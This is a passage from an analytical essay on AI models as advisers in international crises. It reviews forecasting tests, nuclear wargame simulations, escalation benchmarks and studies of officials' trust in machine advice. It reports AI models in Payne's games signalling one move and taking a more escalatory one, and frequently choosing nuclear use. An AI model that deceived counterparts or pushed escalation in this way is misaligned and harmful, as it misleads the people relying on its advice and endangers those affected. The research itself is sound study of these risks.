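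Early events matched the memo well. According to Li and colleagues, the war soon effectively closed the strait, Qatar halted its gas production after nearby attacks, and nine countries were involved by 3 March. Iran's Supreme Leader was dead, but when they wrote in mid-March, a successor had taken over and the war continued. The memo would have helped a president who had expected a quick collapse.

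The probabilities are harder to score because the two most likely scenarios, a long regional war and a stronger hardline government, could easily happen together. The memo would have looked right if either had happened. The prediction about the strait was more specific, but Iran had been threatening for decades to close it, and a competent human adviser would probably have predicted the same.

The prompt could have introduced hindsight, because De Waal wrote it after the war had begun and described the war that happened, including the killing of the Supreme Leader. On 26 February an adviser would also have had to consider limited strikes, an Israeli attack without the United States, and another round of talks. De Waal's question removed that uncertainty by asking Claude about the outcome of one plan.

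The model may also have had information about later events. De Waal checked that all the memo's sources dated from 26 February or earlier, but a list of sources does not show everything a model learned in training or found while searching. Telling a model to ignore later events does not reliably solve the problem, according to research that Li and colleagues cite. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a study of AI forecasting errors, tested three models on 568 past questions. On 27 per cent of them, all three gave the correct answer with more than 95 per cent confidence, and the study flagged these answers as probably leaked. Some of these questions may simply have been easy, but a test on past events cannot readily distinguish easy questions from leaked answers.

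Li and colleagues took much more care, choosing a war that began after the models' training had ended and filtering the news by date. But one answer they date to 28 February discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as Supreme Leader, which their own timeline places on 3 March. The model may have received later information, perhaps through articles that news sites had updated. Li and colleagues also chose the 11 moments after the events, when they already knew which days had mattered.

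De Waal's exercise also has a selection problem. It is one memo about one war, and people are more likely to publish a memo that matches events than one that does not. A fair test would include memos Claude would have written about crises that ended quietly, to see how often it predicted disaster.

### Dated forecasts of rivals' responses

Only forecasts dated and sealed before the event can rule out hindsight. For each crisis, a model would estimate how likely the rival was to accept, make a counter-offer, mobilise or attack in response to each option the government was considering. Once the government had acted, independent judges would score the forecasts for the option it chose, comparing the model with analysts who had the same information and with simple base rates like Rao's. A rule fixed in advance would determine which crises counted, so that quiet ones were not left out.

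The forecasts would have to be about responses that people can observe, because a rival's resolve often stays hidden. In the game with the 80 per cent accurate tool, A asks for only 65 in 44 of 100 crises. Both types of rival accept, so A never learns which type it faced and doesn't notice the tool's 12 mistakes in those crises. The tool is right in 86 per cent of the other 56 crises, so A would overestimate its accuracy.

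The small number of crises is a bigger obstacle. In that game, a tool had to be more than about 71 per cent accurate to prevent any wars. If its true accuracy were 80 per cent, it would take roughly 200 scored crises to show reliably that it was above the threshold. Only a handful of crises a year meet a definition as strict as Rao's, so collecting 200 would take decades. Testers could get results sooner by adding smaller disputes, such as threats of sanctions or arguments over fishing rights, and by asking several questions about each. But a model that predicts well in a fishing dispute may not do so when a government fears for its survival.

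Models also improve much faster than such a record could grow. The Metaculus bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to almost level in about a year, so a record that took decades to build would mostly describe systems no longer in use. Testers could save the information available on each day of a crisis and give it to newer models later, but this would be a fair test only if those models had not already learned how the crisis ended.

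## What AI models do and recommend in simulated crises

An adviser can forecast well and still recommend the wrong thing. A government that expects its rival to fight over a large demand still has to decide whether to ask for less, offer something in exchange, or wait. Researchers have put language models into simulated crises to see what they choose or recommend.

The best-known early experiments date from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2. In each run, one model played all eight countries over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises the results: all five models were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes as far as nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and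 China. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports that they found the models significantly more aggressive than the experts. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

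On each turn, each model chose without seeing the other's choice. It first assessed the situation, its rival's credibility and its own abilities. It then forecast the rival's next action, announced what it intended to do (the signal) and chose what it would really do (the action). The signal and the action could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender, through sanctions and conventional war, to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities. Payne gave each action a value between −95 and 1,000 but showed the models only the descriptions.

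Payne measured bluffing by comparing the models' signals with their actions. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. In the middle range, where most of the options were nuclear, it went further than it had announced 70 per cent of the time. Its rivals could see this record but failed to adapt to it. Payne did not instruct the models to deceive each other, although a game with separate signals and actions encourages deception.

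Over the whole tournament, the models' forecasts of their rivals' actions were accurate to the following degree.

| Model | Average error, in points | Forecasts within 50 points | Forecasts at least 200 points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

These errors are hard to interpret because the scale is uneven. Every escalation short of nuclear signalling, from diplomatic protests to all-out conventional war, has a value between 3 and 100, while a single step near the top can be 150 points. If a model forecast artillery exchanges (60) and the rival launched an all-out conventional war (100), the forecast would count as within 50 points, though a real government would consider it a disastrous mistake.

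Each model predicted its rival's next move, but not how the rival would respond to a particular offer. The two sides also could not end a game by agreeing on a settlement.

Nine of the games could run for up to 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the games without a deadline. Its rivals learned to exploit this, and it lost all four of its games against the other models. It won six of its eight games with a deadline, often by escalating sharply near the end.

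GPT-5.2's opponents kept predicting that it would show more restraint than it did. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, which is 250 on the game's escalation scale. GPT-5.2 instead threatened to destroy major cities, which is 850, and won. In another game, Gemini predicted an all-out conventional war on what proved to be the last turn, but GPT-5.2 ordered several tactical nuclear strikes. The game had an accident rule that sometimes made a nuclear action more extreme than the player intended, and it turned these strikes into a full nuclear attack.

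Payne illustrates these failures with individual cases, which do not show how much average accuracy fell under deadlines. He also acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of a deadline from that of the accompanying story, because the deadline games included the most frightening scenarios, such as an imminent nuclear attack or a plot to overthrow the government. Even so, a model that had learned how a rival behaved in a slow dispute badly misjudged the same rival facing an ultimatum.

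### Why no model made a concession

Eight of the 30 actions involved giving something up, and no model chose any of them in the tournament. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices. The rival reduced its level of escalation on the next turn after only 27 per cent of the 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that".

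Payne's rules discouraged concessions, which crisis bargaining depends on, so these results are weaker evidence against AI advice than they look. A side gained territory by acting more forcefully than its rival, and whatever one side gained the other lost. Fighting wore down both sides' forces, but only territory counted towards victory. Because the rules barely penalised war, they left almost no bargaining range (the set of deals that both sides prefer to war). The instructions also told leaders that backing down would lose them allies or status, or even destroy their country.

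The rules don't explain everything. Models returned to the pre-crisis positions 45 times but never made a symbolic gesture of restraint, which was only five points lower. Accidents raised the level of escalation in 18 of the 21 games. The prompts invited models to consider telling their rivals that the escalation was unintended, which would often be the first thing a leader should say in a real crisis, but no model did.

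The figure that Peters cited is consistent with Payne's paper, which reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games and that at least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in the same share. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of its games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because of the accident rule and once because Gemini chose it.

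### Weaknesses that models named but did not correct

Payne required the models to assess their own abilities on every turn, and some assessments were perceptive. In a game against a copy of itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation", but it escalated dramatically on the same turn. In a game it later lost, GPT-5.2 wrote that its awareness of the situation was not yet producing "strong corrective mechanisms", and it did not change course. Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's repeated false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike. It still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat, and GPT-5.2 destroyed it on that turn.

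This matters for whether leaders understand a model's limits, because an obvious way to learn where a model fails is to ask it. Payne's examples suggest that the model's answer may be correct but have no effect on its recommendation. A leader who reads such a caveat may assume that the recommendation already accounts for it, as a careful analyst's would. If it doesn't, the leader has to correct the recommendation and can't tell from the caveat by how much.

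A record of past errors is more useful, but it can also fail at decisive moments. GPT-5.2's forecasts were 43 points too low on average, so a user who knew this could add 43 to each one. Claude's were 6 points too high on average, which suggests they needed almost no correction, but in the 12-turn game its forecast was 600 points too low on the turn that led to its defeat.

Because Payne prompted the models for a self-assessment every time, their responses may have included doubts on safe turns as well as dangerous ones. Researchers could check whether a model's forecasts are less accurate when its self-assessments include more doubt. If they are, a leader could at least use those doubts to decide when to look for other evidence.

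### Benchmarks that ask for recommendations

The models in Payne's study played leaders. CSIS and the data company Scale AI have tested models on something closer to giving advice, using two benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions put to many models.

In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) put 66,473 questions to seven models. They produced the questions by changing the countries in 400 expert-written scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain.

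The second benchmark, which Scale AI launched in December 2026, covers nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, ERNIE 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3. The benchmark has 151 scenarios, and 76 of them are about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. In those 76, the model can recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The researchers varied the country and the wording, put every question to each model five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

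In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM. Almost all of these were threats, and every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models seem far more restrained here than in Payne's games, but part of the difference comes from counting single answers rather than whole games. His games involved about 31 choices each, counting both sides. If each choice carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, nearly half the games would include it. A government would also consult an adviser many times in a crisis, so a small risk of reckless advice each time could add up.

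The models often changed their answers when a question was repeated. All five answers to an escalation question matched only 43 per cent of the time, from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who wanted a tougher recommendation might only need to ask again. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20 per cent of the time, the chance of getting at least one such answer in five attempts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A leader shown only that answer would not know that the model usually recommended something else.

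However, a model's recommendations can be consistent without being sound. Gemini was the most consistent model in the escalation scenarios, but it was also the most likely to recommend nuclear use and the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

Advice also depended on which country received it. The models recommended nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because good advice should reflect a country's circumstances. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

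Neither benchmark has a set of correct answers, and the researchers had no answers from human experts to compare with the nuclear results. Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026) cautions against using the results to rank models by fitness to support nuclear decisions. The results can show that a model's advice is unstable, but not whether a stable model's advice is good.

The most encouraging result for crisis bargaining comes from a small side test in which the researchers repeated some questions with an added option, "none of the above", and let the models propose something else. In arms-control scenarios, where the original choice was whether to cooperate, models used the new option in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed conditional cooperation. The original list didn't include such offers, so it made the models look less willing to bargain than they were. Payne's list may have had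 a similar effect, because it included one-sided concessions but no way to exchange them.

### How instructions change the advice

If models tend to escalate, their users may be able to correct this. Elbaum and Panter reused Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training that they expected to escalate easily. They ran the game ten times for each version of the settings. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as starting peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation.

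With the original settings, the average score per country was 6.37. Telling the model to think about how to de-escalate before it acted reduced the score to 2.76, a fall of 57 per cent. A more neutral instruction to balance the country's objectives against the risk of provoking its rivals reduced it by 28 per cent. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, reduced it by up to 48 per cent.

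The researchers conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. Their results suggest that a tendency to escalate is not fixed. But adding fewer than 50 words to the instructions greatly changed how the model handled the same starting situation, and an official who wanted more aggressive advice could presumably get it just as easily. A leader may learn more from such advice about the person who wrote the instructions than about the rival.

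The scores also don't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, as Elbaum and Panter acknowledge. An adviser that recommended giving the rival everything it wanted would score very well on escalation. In the tough-or-soft game, A can avoid war by demanding 65 or by demanding nothing, and only the first is good advice. GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games illustrate the problem, since it was the most restrained model and its rivals took advantage of that.

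A wargame by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory suggests that goals matter as much as instructions about risk. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, into a crisis over a long-standing border dispute. AI players set their own aims and described their moves in their own words. In the first version, they avoided war, although there were some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red had new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players avoided war without any demonstrations. In the third, Red had an explicit goal of resolving the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons heavily.

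League and Dawson suggest that escalation may come from the goals a game sets rather than from the models. They ran each version only a few times, do not name the models, and say they cannot separate this explanation from others. Their game, unlike Payne's, also let players write their own moves. They propose running one scenario a few hundred times with one unchanging model, varying only whether players have a set goal and whether they choose their moves from a list.

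The game's design probably isn't the whole explanation. In one of Payne's scenarios, about a country's credibility with its allies, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini threatened major cities within 16 turns. Models also differed widely on identical questions in the nuclear benchmark.

If goals do drive escalation, governments have a practical problem, because a leader who asks for advice almost always has a goal. Asking how best to win the dispute may produce much more dangerous advice than asking for the best settlement the rival would accept without war. The results of Keay's simulations of a conflict over Taiwan may also depend on the aims he gave each side.

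### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Some experts doubt that these games reveal anything about real crises. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that treating games between language models as wargames is a "category error", because wargames exist to study how people make decisions under pressure and a game without people produces data about models. This is a strong objection to using Payne's results to predict what states will do. It is a much weaker objection to using them to decide whether to trust a model's advice, because a government making that decision needs to understand how the model behaves.

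Panda and Reddie also offer an explanation for why models escalate. Public writing about nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than how to back down or accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private. A model that learned from the public record might therefore overestimate a rival's resolve. In the tough-or-soft game, that error would only make A ask for less, but it could be far more dangerous if A feared a surprise attack.

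Payne's results do not show a consistent error of this kind. Gemini overestimated its rivals' aggression and GPT-5.2 underestimated it, although both models had presumably learned from much of the same strategic writing.

Payne's instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic, so some of the erratic behaviour may have been acting, though he replies that each model kept its own style when it changed sides. A more serious limitation is that the models played leaders rather than advisers. An adviser's user can reject a recommendation, ask for alternatives or add facts that the model lacks. Payne told Axios that nobody is giving a chatbot control of missiles, but that models are already "advising and shaping the discussion of human strategists" (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026). His games can show what kinds of reasoning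 might enter that discussion, but not how strategists would respond to it.

These results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all released newer models since Payne's tournament and the nuclear benchmark, and the models in the 2025 benchmark are older still. Newer models will not necessarily be safer or behave alike. In an informal test, *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5.5's willingness to launch a strike depended heavily on the nationality of the civilians the strike would kill, while Claude Opus 5.5 did not show this pattern. A government would need to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents, and repeat the tests after every update.

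### Human teams with and without AI advice

None of these experiments included a person who received the advice and made the decision. In NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), a George Mason University wargame, ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes games in which intelligence officers do use AI assistants. These games let officers try out new tools and share feedback on what works best, but that feedback doesn't measure whether the tools help them reach a settlement. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether models' tendencies change the outcome when people and machines decide together.

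In a direct test, human teams would bargain over a prize they could divide. The organisers would give each team a secret cost of war, so only the organisers would know the true bargaining range. They would then randomly assign each team an AI adviser, a human analyst with the same information, or no adviser.

The organisers would mainly measure how often the teams settled, but they would also record how the teams divided the prize and how much value they lost by fighting. In the tough-or-soft game, a settlement preserves the full 100, while war destroys 15 if B is tough and 40 if B is soft. Unlike an escalation score, these measures would show whether an adviser kept the peace by giving too much away.

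Such an experiment could be fairly small if the effect is large. In the first version of that game, the 80 per cent accurate tool reduced the share of games that ended in war from 40 per cent to 8 per cent. About 27 games with advice and 27 without would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a reduction that large at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. Detecting a fall from 40 to 20 per cent would require about 80 games with advice and 80 without. The players would know that no real city was at risk, so the experiment could not reproduce the fear of a real crisis.

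The organisers could test the two conditions separately by varying the adviser's accuracy and by telling only some teams how often it was wrong. They should also let teams play repeatedly against rivals who know about the adviser and may try to deceive it.

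## How well officials judge uncertainty and machine advice

Leaders who receive a forecast about a rival usually already have an opinion of that rival. To use the forecast well, they have to know how often such forecasts and their own opinions are wrong. Researchers know a good deal about how well officials judge their own certainty, but much less about how officials respond to machine advice. They know almost nothing about how heads of government do either.

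### How often officials are right when they feel sure

The best evidence on officials' certainty comes from Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. Between 2015 and 2023 he surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who were studying at the NATO Defense College, the US National War College and two similar institutions. About three-quarters were military officers and the rest civilians. Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. In most groups more than 90 per cent of those invited took part, so the results do not depend on a small group who were especially eager to participate.

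The officials made 63,130 estimates. Statements they gave a 90 per cent chance of being true were true 57 per cent of the time, while those they gave a 10 per cent chance were true 32 per cent of the time. Even when they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

Friedman compared them with the public volunteers who made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project, a research tournament, and with paid online workers who took the same survey as one of his war college groups.

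| Stated chance that a statement is true | True for officials | True for Good Judgment Project volunteers | True for online workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 75% | 55% |
| 95% | 62% | 85% | 55% |

The comparison with the tournament volunteers is rough because they answered different questions. The officials were about as overconfident as the online workers, who are the better comparison group.

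On average, the officials gave higher probabilities to true statements than to false ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out most of the benefit. Friedman scored them by the average squared gap between their estimates and the truth, so lower scores are better, and answering 50 per cent every time gives a score of 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68 per cent of officials would have done better by answering 50 per cent every time. 96 per cent would have improved their scores by being less certain about every answer.

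They also leaned towards believing whichever statement they were shown. Friedman tested this by asking half of a group how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half how likely it was that ISIS had killed more. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent. Across 280 such questions, they added up to 110 per cent.

If this habit carries over to crises, the wording of a question affects the answer. An official who asks whether a rival is preparing to attack will tend to overestimate the chance of an attack, while one who asks whether the same rival is only preparing to defend itself will tend to overestimate the chance of that instead. Friedman's example is the American debate in 2002 over Iraq's aluminium tubes, in which analysts concentrated on whether the tubes were for enriching uranium and gave too little weight to the correct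 explanation, that they were for conventional rockets. An AI system could help, but only if someone asks it to give a probability for every explanation at once.

These were quick answers to a survey, and Friedman treats them as a measure of intuition, not of the judgements that governments reach after weeks of work. Careful analysis can instead be underconfident, as a study he cites found for 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. But he points out that senior leaders often skip such analysis. Members of the George W. Bush administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq, and relied on an intuition that American forces could easily stabilise the country. Most of Friedman's questions were about facts, whereas a bargainer needs predictions. The officials' predictions were even more overconfident than their answers about facts,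 though the prediction questions may have been harder.

### What two minutes of training changed

Before the survey, Friedman gave 689 officials a short text with figures showing that earlier groups had been badly overconfident. They spent about two minutes reading it. Their average score was 0.274, better than the 0.291 averaged by 643 officials who did not see the text. Nearly all of the improvement came from greater caution.

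This is a large improvement from two minutes of training, and it suggests that officials are overconfident partly because they never get feedback. Every group told Friedman that this kind of feedback was new to them. But the trained officials still did worse, on average, than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. They also took the survey right after reading the text, so nobody knows whether the effect would last until a crisis months later.

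### Why overconfidence spoils good advice

Friedman's surveys did not include machine advice, so any conclusions about it are inferences. An official who is used to hearing colleagues say "90 per cent" and be wrong may assume that a model's 90 per cent is no more reliable, which would be a mistake if the model is well calibrated. The official may also expect too much of a calibrated forecast. An event with a 70 per cent chance fails to happen three times in ten, and people tend to distrust a normally reliable system after seeing it fail, according to research cited in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023).

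A's leader can make a third mistake even after reading the model perfectly. In the tough-or-soft game, the leader demands 90 unless the chance that B is tough is above 62.5 per cent. Suppose the leader feels 90 per cent sure that B is soft, but such judgments are right 57 per cent of the time, as they were for Friedman's officials. The real chance that B is tough is then 43 per cent, but the leader thinks it is 10 per cent.

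A tool that is 80 per cent accurate now gives a "tough" result. The leader knows the tool's accuracy and combines it correctly with a starting belief of 10 per cent:

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

This is far below 62.5 per cent, so the leader still makes the large demand. A leader who started from the true figure of 43 per cent would reach 75 per cent and ask for less. Because the overconfident leader never acts on the tool's warnings, war follows in 43 per cent of such crises, compared with about 9 per cent when the leader starts from the true figure.

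The overconfident leader would change course only if the tool were about 94 per cent accurate, while the other leader would do so at about 69 per cent. The second condition, that leaders understand the models' limits, is therefore harder to meet than it sounds, because a leader who understands a model's limits exactly can still waste its advice by being overconfident in their own judgment.

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to treat the chance as closer to 60 per cent than 90. A leader who did this would act on the tool's warning, and the risk would fall to about 9 per cent. Two minutes of training would probably not be enough. Such training moved officials' estimates closer to 50 per cent, from an average of 28 points away to 23. A leader whose confidence shrank in the same proportion would go from 90 per cent sure that B is soft to about 83, and would still make the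 large demand after a "tough" result.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn directly studied how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, respond to machine advice. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then usually received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

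The researchers expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. To test this, they measured participants' familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it. The estimated chance that a participant changed an answer after AI advice followed this pattern.

| | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
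|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with AI | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge of AI | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience of AI | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

On the combined measure, the peak came at about the average level. If the same is true of political leaders, a leader who has read some articles about AI and tried a chatbot may be more easily swayed than one who has done neither.

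However, these figures include changes made after right advice as well as wrong, so a change was not always a mistake. Participants who had done badly in the practice rounds provide better evidence that knowledge of AI helps. In this group, about half of the changes made by those with little AI background corrected an error and the rest introduced one, while nearly 70 per cent of the changes made by those with the most background corrected an error.

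The estimates for the most knowledgeable people are also shaky, because only 25 participants answered both AI quiz questions correctly. The study compared different people at one moment, so it does not show that taking a course on AI would move a leader along the curve, or that a short briefing would harm a complete beginner by moving them to the peak.

Another result is a bigger problem for the condition that leaders understand the models' limits. Participants who trusted AI less than average paid little attention to whether the system had been extensively tested, while those who trusted it more than average did respond to this information. Even an excellent test record may therefore have little effect on a leader who is already suspicious of AI.

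Horowitz and Kahn defend their use of ordinary adults partly by noting that fairly junior personnel, not people working in the White House, identify aircraft. That is reasonable for the experiment, but it also limits what can be inferred from the results about presidents.

### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had been to university.

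In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. These are shares of all such rounds, including those in which the AI was right. The researchers estimate that when the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

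The cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly. The public managed 52 per cent, about what guessing would achieve. It makes sense for someone who is guessing to follow advice from a supposedly well-tested system, so some of the public's greater reliance on the AI may have been reasonable. But the public still relied on it more after the researchers accounted for practice scores and AI background, which suggests that something else about the cadets mattered. Kahn and colleagues think it may be their training, but acknowledge they cannot prove this. West Point also selects its students carefully, so the cadets may have differed from the public before they arrived.

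The study also reports that the cadets rejected right advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and concludes that both groups were more likely to distrust good advice than to accept bad advice. The cadets' figure is probably misleading, and their true rate of rejection could be far lower. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and AI advice came in about 44 per cent of them, or roughly 520 rounds across all cadets. The analysis covers 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. It counts advice as followed only if the person switched answers, so a cadet who was already right and stayed right would count as having rejected right advice. The AI was right in about half of the rounds, so the reported figure would mean that the cadets rejected almost nine in ten pieces of right advice.

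The finding closest to calibrated trust is that cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Among the public, the difference was negligible. Whether the adviser was a person or a machine hardly mattered to the cadets.

Cadets who consider how well an adviser was tested are trying to understand its limits, as the second condition requires, but the descriptions of testing in this experiment didn't help them. The researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random, so advisers described as well tested were wrong as often as the others. Such descriptions are useful only if they are true, so a government buying software needs to see the error rates and not just the vendor's account of them.

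Kahn and colleagues mention several other limits. They could measure mistakes people made by following bad advice, but not mistakes made because no warning came. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after ChatGPT had made AI much more familiar. The researchers argue that this does not undermine the comparison, since the aircraft task was the same, but people's expectations of AI may well have changed.

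The biggest difference from crisis bargaining is that participants had a guide to the aircraft's visible features, so in the easier rounds a careful person could check the AI's answer by looking. A leader has no similar way to check a model's estimate of a rival's resolve, so even a well-trained sceptic may not know which advice to reject.

### Security professionals

Studies of more experienced people tend to find that they are cautious about machine advice. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence*, ran two survey experiments with US national security experts. In one, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had.

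Giving too little weight to a machine's analysis could help or harm peace, depending on what the intelligence shows. In the tough-or-soft game, a leader who gives too little weight to a "soft" result may ask for less and avoid a war, while one who does the same with a "tough" result may ignore a warning that would have prevented a war. The experiment shows that experts treat a machine's analysis differently, but it doesn't show whether they give it the weight its record deserves. Testing that would require a machine with a known record.

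In the other experiment, the experts thought retaliation was more justified when a rival's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed American troops than when the accident involved only human operators. These results suggest that a government would excuse a rival's mistake less readily if a machine made it than if a person did.

Israeli military personnel were also wary of machine advice. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 of them, using a close copy of a real AI system for choosing targets. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike might cause high collateral damage, although many people fear automation bias in such systems. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation.

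People may behave differently when researchers are watching. Early reports from the war in Gaza claimed that operators approved an AI system's targets within seconds. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence level commanders had chosen to accept. If so, whether individual operators trust a machine too much is only part of the question, because their commanders may already have decided how much error to tolerate.

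For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. He showed them short descriptions of AI systems with randomly varied features and asked how much they trusted each one. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones.

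These officers say they would trust a better system more, which is encouraging, but they may find this harder to do in a real crisis. Lushenko notes that his survey did not reproduce a crisis's anxiety and lack of sleep. Although his title refers to the war room, the survey asked about a new military technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions included how many civilians had died, whereas a leader who consults a model about a rival's resolve does not know the outcome beforehand.

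One officer's comment shows how hard it can be to ask for the right evidence. For strike systems that nobody could be held accountable for, the officer wrote, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy." In technical use, precision is the share of a system's alarms that are correct, while accuracy is the share of all its answers that are correct. The imaginary warning system described earlier was 95 per cent accurate, but only 27 per cent of its warnings came before a real attack. An officer who asked for 95 per cent without saying which measure they meant could end up with that system.

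### Professionals who think AI will replace them

In *Artificial Intelligence and the "Great Machine" Problem* (Whyte, 2025), national security decision-makers took part in a simulated crisis. Some saw AI shaping important events, some had AI as a limited aid to human analysis, and some encountered no AI. Those who saw AI shaping events became wary and reluctant to act assertively, while the other participants did not show the same restraint.

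Training affected how participants responded, but neither training nor the restraint seemed to help those who believed that AI could fully replace their profession. According to the VCU Wilder School, Whyte's department at Virginia Commonwealth University, this small group took risks and rushed ahead when facing an AI-based threat. The school describes the study's participants as almost 700 American and European professionals, but the paper's abstract says they came from across the United States.

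Most of this evidence is about facing threats that involve AI, not receiving advice from it, so it is only indirect evidence about AI advice. But it suggests that a person's general beliefs about AI can outweigh what they have learned about it. For example, a leader convinced that machines will soon surpass all human experts may pay little attention to a system's error rates.

A second, more relevant study by Whyte used two large simulations with military and policy professionals, according to the VCU Wilder School. Participants had no AI, AI as a decision-support tool, or AI with the authority to make decisions. When AI was in charge, they hesitated and asked for more intelligence. When it was only an aid, they behaved much as people normally do in a crisis. This counts against the fear that merely having an AI adviser will make professionals reckless or passive, but it gives no sign that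 the adviser helped them handle the crisis better.

In several of these studies, trained people were reluctant to follow machine advice, which does not fit the common fear that officials will obey a machine blindly. Trained people can still rely on machines too much, though, and the experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment often followed wrong suggestions. Reluctance can also be harmful. In the tough-or-soft game, a leader who underrated an accurate tool ignored it and kept running a high risk of war.

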